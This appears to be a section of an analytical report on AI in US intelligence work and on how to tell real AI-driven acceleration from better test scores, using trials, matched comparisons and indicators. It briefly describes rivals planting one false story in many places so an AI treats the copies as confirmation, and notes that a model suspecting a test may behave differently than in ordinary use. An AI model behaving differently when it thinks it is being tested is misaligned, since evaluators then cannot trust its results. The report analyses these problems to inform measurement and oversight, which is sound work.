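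The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) adds that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, uses the stronger phrase "fully autonomous". Ellis's description could fit either a program that summarises foreign newspapers or a far more capable agent that chooses its sources, weighs them and reaches a judgement.

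Ellis also plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" in the next few years, and expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. He promised that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But he also expects the coworkers to help draft key judgements, which are a report's main conclusions, and drafting those is a large part of the thinking.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said on 30 June that the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology but that "only people can decide which path to follow". He also reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, though this figure does not measure what the CIA achieves with them. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reported that revised Pentagon principles would let AI initiate an action while a person monitors it, whereas people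 currently take the first step.

A government is not guaranteed access to models built by leading AI companies in its own country. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks and powered Maven's language tools. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

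American officials discuss this work more openly than their British and Chinese counterparts. Britain's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has discussed frontier models in detail, but mainly in relation to software flaws and cyberattacks rather than written assessments. China's services disclose even less. Ellis reported that the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on technology, including China's use of AI, but the reports are secret. Outsiders can't judge whether American analysts have gained on Chinese ones because they can't see what the Chinese analysts are doing.

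### The official standard for a good report

US intelligence agencies define good analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). After inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress required stronger checks on finished intelligence, which led to the directive (Belfer Center, 2024). Its five standards, as ODNI summarises them, require analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of tradecraft.

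Under those rules, a report should

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. explain its uncertainty;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternatives;
5. be relevant to its readers and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain any change from earlier judgements;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where it helps.

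A language model can plausibly help analysts write clearly, consider alternatives and compare new reports with earlier ones. Assessing credibility is harder, because two informants may send equally fluent reports and the reason to doubt one may be something his handler noticed but never wrote down.

ODNI's *ICD 203* requires every agency to evaluate its reports against these standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, an academic critique, identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the rules consistently, that the rules capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. AI makes the last two harder to rely on, because a model can write a balanced report with careful caveats whether or not its conclusion is right. If the CIA's AI assistants check every draft against the rules, the agency's ratings could rise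 without its reports becoming more accurate.

Accuracy, the eighth rule, is therefore the most important test of AI-written reports. Agencies could attach probabilities to judgements made with and without AI on similar questions, then score both sets, as forecasting contests do.

### The case for a strategic shift

NGA acknowledges that it receives more data than its analysts can process. AI could change the strategic balance if it finds important evidence in the data analysts never reach, early enough for leaders to act on it.

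Even a mediocre model can help analysts a great deal when they search large sets of images. Suppose that 100 out of a million images each show a missile launcher, and analysts have time to look at 50,000. If they choose at random and recognise 84% of the launchers they see, they will find about four.

Now suppose AI scans all the images first. It recognises 60% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. The analysts receive 60 real launchers among about 10,000 false alarms. They have time to check them all, and they confirm about 50 of the launchers. They find twelve times as many launchers with a fifth of the effort, although the AI is less accurate than they are. The 84% and 60% are loosely based on the Maven tests, and the other numbers are invented. Real analysts know where to look, so AI would help them less, but the gain could still be large.

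Faster analysis can also let agencies use evidence before it goes out of date. If a launcher moves every six hours, an eight-hour analysis is too late, while a one-hour analysis leaves time to act. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, proposes running collection, analysis and distribution at the same time instead of one after another. Analysts who noticed a gap could then request new images while the event was still under way.

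AI could also make reports easier to audit. An article in The Cipher Brief points out that finished reports usually don't come with a record of the alternatives the analyst considered, and argues that AI tools make it practical to keep one.

The advantage from using AI to read secret material might last longer than an advantage in public forecasting, because a rival that buys a similar model still lacks the other country's satellites, informants and archives of intercepted messages. Such AI would therefore help most where a state collects a lot of material but reads only a small part of it.

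### Shared errors, planted evidence and overtrust

If many analysts use the same model, they can repeat its mistakes and seem to confirm one another. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and each report is right 80% of the time. Three independent reports in favour of the claim raise the odds to $4^3$, or 64 to one, a probability of about 98%. If all three rest on one model's reading of the same document, they are worth only one report, and a reader who treats them as independent will put the probability at about 98% when it should be 80%.

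Using several companies' models should reduce this problem. The Pentagon is already reducing its dependence on one supplier, though its concern is access. The improvement may be modest, because different models are trained on much of the same text and can misread a document in the same way.

Rivals can also exploit a system that reads everything. They could plant one false story in hundreds of places, and a model might treat the copies as independent confirmation. Human analysts make this mistake too, but an automated system could repeat the error in many reports before anyone noticed.

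Secret files may not be safe from tampering either. *Cyberattack breaches CIA and two other US intelligence agencies* (Israel National News, November 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the breach involved an AI-powered hacking tool and that investigators were looking at possible Chinese involvement. An intruder who could change files as well as read them could mislead every analyst whose AI relied on those files, though a breach is not evidence that anyone planted false information.

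Human review can let many false alarms through even when a person checks every detection. In the launcher example, analysts had to reject about 10,000 false alarms. If they wrongly approved 1% of them, they would report 100 nonexistent launchers alongside the 50 real ones. If they were tired or trusted the software too much and approved 10%, they would report 1,000. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification are a "no-fail mission", and neither result would meet that standard.

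Overtrust is probably a greater danger with written assessments, because a false sentence is harder to spot than a yellow box around an empty field. Analysts also learn their trade partly by writing drafts and defending them to senior colleagues. If AI writes the drafts, agencies may eventually have fewer people who can recognise a bad one.

Better analysis cannot make up for evidence that nobody collected. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a service to which leaders delegate both their senses and their sense-making. AI in analysis mainly improves the sense-making. Suppose an agency collects the decisive evidence in 40% of crises but notices it in only a fifth of those, so it has warning in 8% of crises. If AI raises that fifth to nine-tenths, the agency will have warning in 36% of crises, but better analysis alone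 cannot raise that figure above 40%.

Leaders also have to act on warnings. If they act on half of them, the share of crises with a useful warning still rises from 4% to 18%. That is a large gain, so limits on collection and decision-making weaken the case for a strategic shift but do not refute it. The case is strongest when AI searches for something a person can then verify, such as a launcher or a shipment. It is much weaker when AI judges what a foreign leader intends, because the evidence may not exist in any file and a persuasive mistake is hard to catch.

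### What outsiders cannot know

The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and Syria Maven aided. Outsiders don't know the system's current error rates, what the CIA's AI-generated report was about, whether its conclusions were right, or whether it helped any leader make a better decision. Officials have more reason to publicize successes than mistakes, so their statements are a biased sample.

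The agencies may lack some of this information themselves. Maven is part of a wider Pentagon effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for that effort or tracked progress towards them.

Budgets are the easiest to find of the public records that could still count as evidence. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 financial year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. This shows that its leaders value the systems, but governments also spend heavily on technology that disappoints.

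Staffing levels would be more informative. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the Army should be able to cut its targeting staffs or move people to other jobs, and large changes would be hard to hide. But steady staffing would not disprove the claim, because the same staff might be covering far more targets.

Independent investigations of strikes can uncover errors that a military denies. They would be much stronger evidence about AI if the Pentagon disclosed, even years later, which strikes had relied on Maven. Inspectors general, who already have access to secret records, could publish error rates without naming targets or sources.

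The best evidence on written intelligence may come from declassified reports. ICD 203 assigns numerical ranges to terms such as "likely" (55% to 80%), so historians could score old judgements against what happened. They could compare AI-written reports with human ones only if the agencies had recorded which were which. NGA already labels its machine-made products, and Federal News Network reports that intelligence officers have standards for citing AI-generated material. If agencies keep those labels in their archives, historians will be able to make a fair comparison when the reports become public, though that could take decades.

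## How to tell real acceleration from better test scores

Public evidence that AI can do hard work in cyber operations, drug discovery and intelligence analysis is much stronger than the evidence that it has changed who is ahead. A better test score shows only that a model got better at a test. Acceleration is a fall in the time or cost of producing a finished, valid result, compared with what would have happened without the AI. Most of the difficulty in measuring acceleration comes from having to estimate what would have happened, since nobody can observe it.

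### From capability to a strategic shift

The argument that agents will shift the strategic balance has four premises.

1. Agents can do the tasks.
2. Those tasks limit the pace of the field.
3. One side gains more than the other, or gains sooner.
4. The other side cannot adapt in time.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a 24% chance ($0.7^4$).

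*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on AI research, points out that research output tends to rise less than the speed of individual tasks, because human labour is only part of what research needs. Drug discovery is an extreme case. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for clinical trials and the failures within them. In cyber operations, Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw. If AI helped defenders fix every such flaw, intruders could still use the methods behind the other 69%, such as stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls.

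| Case | Agents can do the tasks | The tasks limit the pace | One side gains more or sooner | The other can't adapt in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Yes, with no active defenders | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating | Yes, on two hardened products | Not tested | Partly: vetted defenders get more help | Not tested |
| Real intrusions | Yes, in some attacks | Partly: labour limits the number of victims | Unclear | Mixed: Hugging Face caught the intruder, but slowly |
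| Project Glasswing | Yes, for finding flaws | No: fixing them takes longer | Partly: slow patchers lose | Partly: most reported flaws have no known patch |
| AI-designed drugs | Partly: good molecules, unproven benefit | Mostly no | No evidence | No evidence |
| Laboratory agents | Partly: in tests on cells | Doubtful | Not tested | Not tested |
| Forecasting contests | Yes, on questions with deadlines | Doubtful | Probably not: rivals can buy similar tools | Probably not |
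| Project Maven | Partly: faster, but of unknown accuracy | Yes, for searching images | Plausible but unmeasured | Unknown |

The evidence gets weaker from left to right. Glasswing comes closest to supporting the whole argument, but only for the narrow claim that attackers gain on organisations that patch slowly, and attacks had not increased correspondingly by early November. The premise about adaptation has the least evidence because most tests don't include an opponent.

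### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI, or which tasks AI may be used on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

The best-known trial of AI at work is now history as a measurement, because it used models from early 2025 or before. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers for METR. They completed 246 tasks on large projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each programmer listed real tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers measured

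$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

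The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The 39-percentage-point gap between the perceived and measured effects still matters because many claims about AI at work rely on users' own estimates of what it saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
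|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI probably helped more than the second trial suggests, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

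A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that take two hours each with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

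The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

But the 66% could be misleading too. Without AI, the programmer might never have done the 20-hour tasks, in which case finishing them quickly saved no time. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median worker said they were three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time but isn't important to the project.

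Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

A trial at Microsoft is closer to cyber defence work. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 freelancers with experience of managing who can log in to company systems. About half could see suggestions from an AI agent. On four tasks, this group scored an average of 2.66 out of 4 and took 40 minutes, compared with 1.80 and 62 minutes for the others.

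That is a saving of 35%, but the researchers report 43% because people without the agent would have needed more than 62 minutes to reach the same accuracy. Comparing times at equal accuracy is right because otherwise a tool that helped people get wrong answers quickly would look like a success.

The result is good evidence that an agent can help defenders with routine work, but Microsoft was testing its own product in a simulated company. People with the agent scored only 0.46 out of 1 at finding missing protections, compared with 0.15 for people without it. The trial had no attackers, so it can't show whether the extra accuracy would have kept them out.

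Trials of AI face problems that older trials didn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI and that a developer may update the model halfway through. It also recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, where many fields accept 0.05. Microsoft's overall results meet the 0.005 threshold, but neither of METR's estimates from the second trial meets even the 0.05 threshold.

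Trials are also slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months, during which the models keep changing. It therefore recommends studying how people and AI work together as well as how large the gain is. An explanation of why an agent helped is more likely than a single percentage to remain useful after the next model is released.

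### Staggered access and matched comparisons

An organisation that won't withhold AI from randomly chosen staff may still introduce it in stages. Researchers can then compare teams that have the tool with similar teams still waiting for it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a study of this kind by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour.

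This works only if the order in which teams get access is unrelated to how well they were already doing. Glasswing and Daybreak don't meet that condition, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got access first, and the defenders they chose were probably already better than others at fixing flaws.

Without a planned rollout, researchers can match AI users with similar non-users, as the IQVIA Institute did for drug programmes. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see, such as company size, and not for a habit of picking easier targets.

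Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, combined matching with a comparison over time. They took 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises security incidents, and matched them with 88 similar organisations that had not. They then compared how each group's speed had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. In a made-up example, adopters cut the time per incident from 100 minutes to 60, while the matched group went from 100 to 80 without the tool. The estimated effect is

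$$1 - \frac{60/100}{80/100} = 25\%$$

and not the 40% that the adopters alone would suggest, because some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

In the real data, covering 95,522 incidents, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster by the third month, with no clear difference in the first two. The p-value of 0.049 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 51%. When the researchers removed the minimum incident length, the estimate fell to 23% and was no longer statistically significant.

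The researchers also acknowledge that some organisations may have bought Copilot because their security budgets had grown. Those organisations could have hired more analysts at the same time. The study is a useful early sign from live operations, but it's weaker evidence than the trial with freelancers. It also tested an assistant from 2024, not a long-horizon agent.

### Before-and-after series

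The simplest study design is to track a metric over the years. It can cover a whole field, but something other than AI that changed over the same period may have caused any change in the metric.

A sharp speed-up in cybercrime may look like the result of AI automation but have a different cause. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher's explanation is that the first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in.

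Mandiant, the Google incident-response business where Kutscher works, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Verizon attributes more to AI, saying attackers are using it to cut the time needed to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Mandiant's caution is more persuasive because a company that sells protection has little to gain from playing down a new threat.

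Defenders got slower at patching over the same period. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch flaws known to be under attack rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

The data end in November 2025, five months before Glasswing began, so the surge in AI discoveries since then doesn't explain the increase. According to TechTarget, the typical organisation already had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11. These figures are therefore a baseline for judging the newer models. If the median rose by another 11 days in 2026, to 54, that would only continue the existing trend.

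### Three distortions

Even a well-designed study can mislead if models already solve nearly all of its tasks or have seen similar ones in training. AISI's six longest short tasks can no longer separate the best models, because those models solve nearly all of them. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers with AI built a simple web server 56% faster. The task probably resembled much of the model's training data, so the result may be a poor guide to less familiar work.

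Counting output instead of valid results can also make acceleration look greater than it is. Becker and colleagues describe studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and the number of changes submitted. AI can raise these numbers by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three. Bug reports can likewise increase without more flaws being fixed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a surge in reports while repairs stagnated, and links the backlog to the closure of programmes at curl and HackerOne that paid people to report flaws.

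Finally, a model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so its results may not carry over.

### Figures for both sides

Showing that the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted requires numbers for both sides. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of software flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%.

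Costs matter as well as counts. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement must include what an operation is worth and what it costs to both sides. The Belfer Center summarises the resulting definition as a comparison between

$$\text{benefit of attack} - \text{cost of attack}$$

and

$$\text{benefit of defence} - \text{cost of defence}$$

Slayton applied this to Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machinery. The attack succeeded technically, but it probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 for taking over Zero Energy is only part of one of the four terms. Nobody knows what a real intruder would gain from such a network, or what its owner would have to spend to stop the attack.

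Without such figures, it's easy to argue either way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders.

The answer can also depend on which attackers and defenders one compares. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes a contest between one attacker and one defender from the contest among everyone online. A bank with a good security team could pull ahead of the gang targeting it even while attackers overall gained on defenders.

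An average can hide a change that helps some firms and hurts others. If 80 large firms patch in 20 days and 20 small ones take 100, the average is 36 days. If AI then cuts the large firms' time to 10 days, but the small firms can't cope with the extra patches and slip to 130, the average still improves to 34.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms (80) | 20 days | 10 days |
| Small firms (20) | 100 days | 130 days |
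| Average of all firms | 36 days | 34 days |
| Median firm | 20 days | 10 days |

Both the average and the median improve, but small firms are worse off than before, and criminals can target them.

Real data contain similar splits. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall, but for 122 days in espionage cases. Better detection of ordinary criminals could lower the overall figure without any improvement against foreign spies, who matter more to the balance between states. In the customer-support study, the 14% average gain combined large gains for newer staff with no significant gain for the most skilled, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). If the same pattern held in intelligence work, a country with few experienced analysts would gain more than one with many.

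### Indicators for each field

Published lists of indicators already exist for cyber operations. Healey and Jain, writing for Lawfare, sort them into threat, vulnerability and consequence, which cover whether defenders are disrupting attackers, reducing their own weaknesses and suffering less damage. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier passes on Healey's advice to follow trends and start with data that companies already publish.

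In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for AI research that include how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes mistakes that people miss. They stress that no single metric is enough. For instance, a company's growing use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in its AI-generated work were also rising.

The table below lists published baselines. The last two columns cover acceleration. Most versions of the strategic argument require acceleration, but it does not alone show a shift in the balance.

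| Indicator | Baseline | Data source | Result for acceleration | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber:** median time to patch flaws under attack | 43 days, up from 32 | Verizon, through Tenable | Well below 32 days, with as many flaws to fix | 43 days or more |
| **Cyber:** share of those flaws fully fixed | 26%, down from 38% | Verizon, through Help Net Security | Well above 38% | 26% or less |
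| **Cyber:** average time from patch to exploitation | About −7 days | Kutscher | Earlier attacks on the same kinds of software | No change, or a different mix of targets |
| **Cyber:** median time intruders go unnoticed | 14 days; 122 for espionage | Kutscher | Both figures fall | Only the overall figure falls |
| **Drugs:** phase 2 success rate | 29% or about 40%, depending on the source | PitchBook; ProMarket | AI-enabled programmes clearly beat matched peers | They do no better than peers |
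| **Drugs:** total development time | As long as at any time in a decade | Roland | Shorter for AI-enabled programmes than for peers | Faster design but the same total |
| **Drugs:** new active substances launched | 79 in 2025; 70–80 a year expected | IQVIA Institute | Several years well above 80 | Launches stay at 70–80 |
| **Intelligence:** scored accuracy per analyst hour | None published | Agencies' internal records | Same accuracy in fewer hours, or better accuracy in the same hours | More reports, no more accurate |
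| **Intelligence:** objects correctly identified in images | About 60% for Maven, 84% for analysts | Older public tests | More confirmed finds per hour, with no more false alarms | More detections but also more errors |

The negative number for exploitation means that attacks typically began a week before the patch came out. Heaton's median delay of 272 days isn't comparable, because it starts when a flaw is published, not when the patch comes out. Median patch times also differ between sources, at 87 days for Moody's and 43 for Verizon. Either source could show a trend, but switching from one to the other would make patch times appear to halve or double even if they hadn't changed.

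The IQVIA Institute's forecast for new medicines is more useful than most baselines because it is based on the drugs now in late development and past success rates, which makes it a rough estimate of what will happen if AI changes nothing. However, even excellent work by today's agents could leave the number of new medicines unchanged into the 2030s. Phase 2 results should come sooner, and they test the step where AI has yet to show an advantage.

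Intelligence analysis has the largest gap in evidence. Agencies could calculate forecast accuracy per analyst hour from staff time and forecasts with probabilities attached, both of which they control, but no agency appears to publish this measure. Counting reports would be a poor substitute, because analysts with AI could write twice as many assessments and still forecast no better than someone who answered 50% every time.

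Secrecy need not prevent measurement. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share their most sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government officials. Intelligence agencies could do the same with scored forecasts, although the public would then have to trust the auditors' findings.
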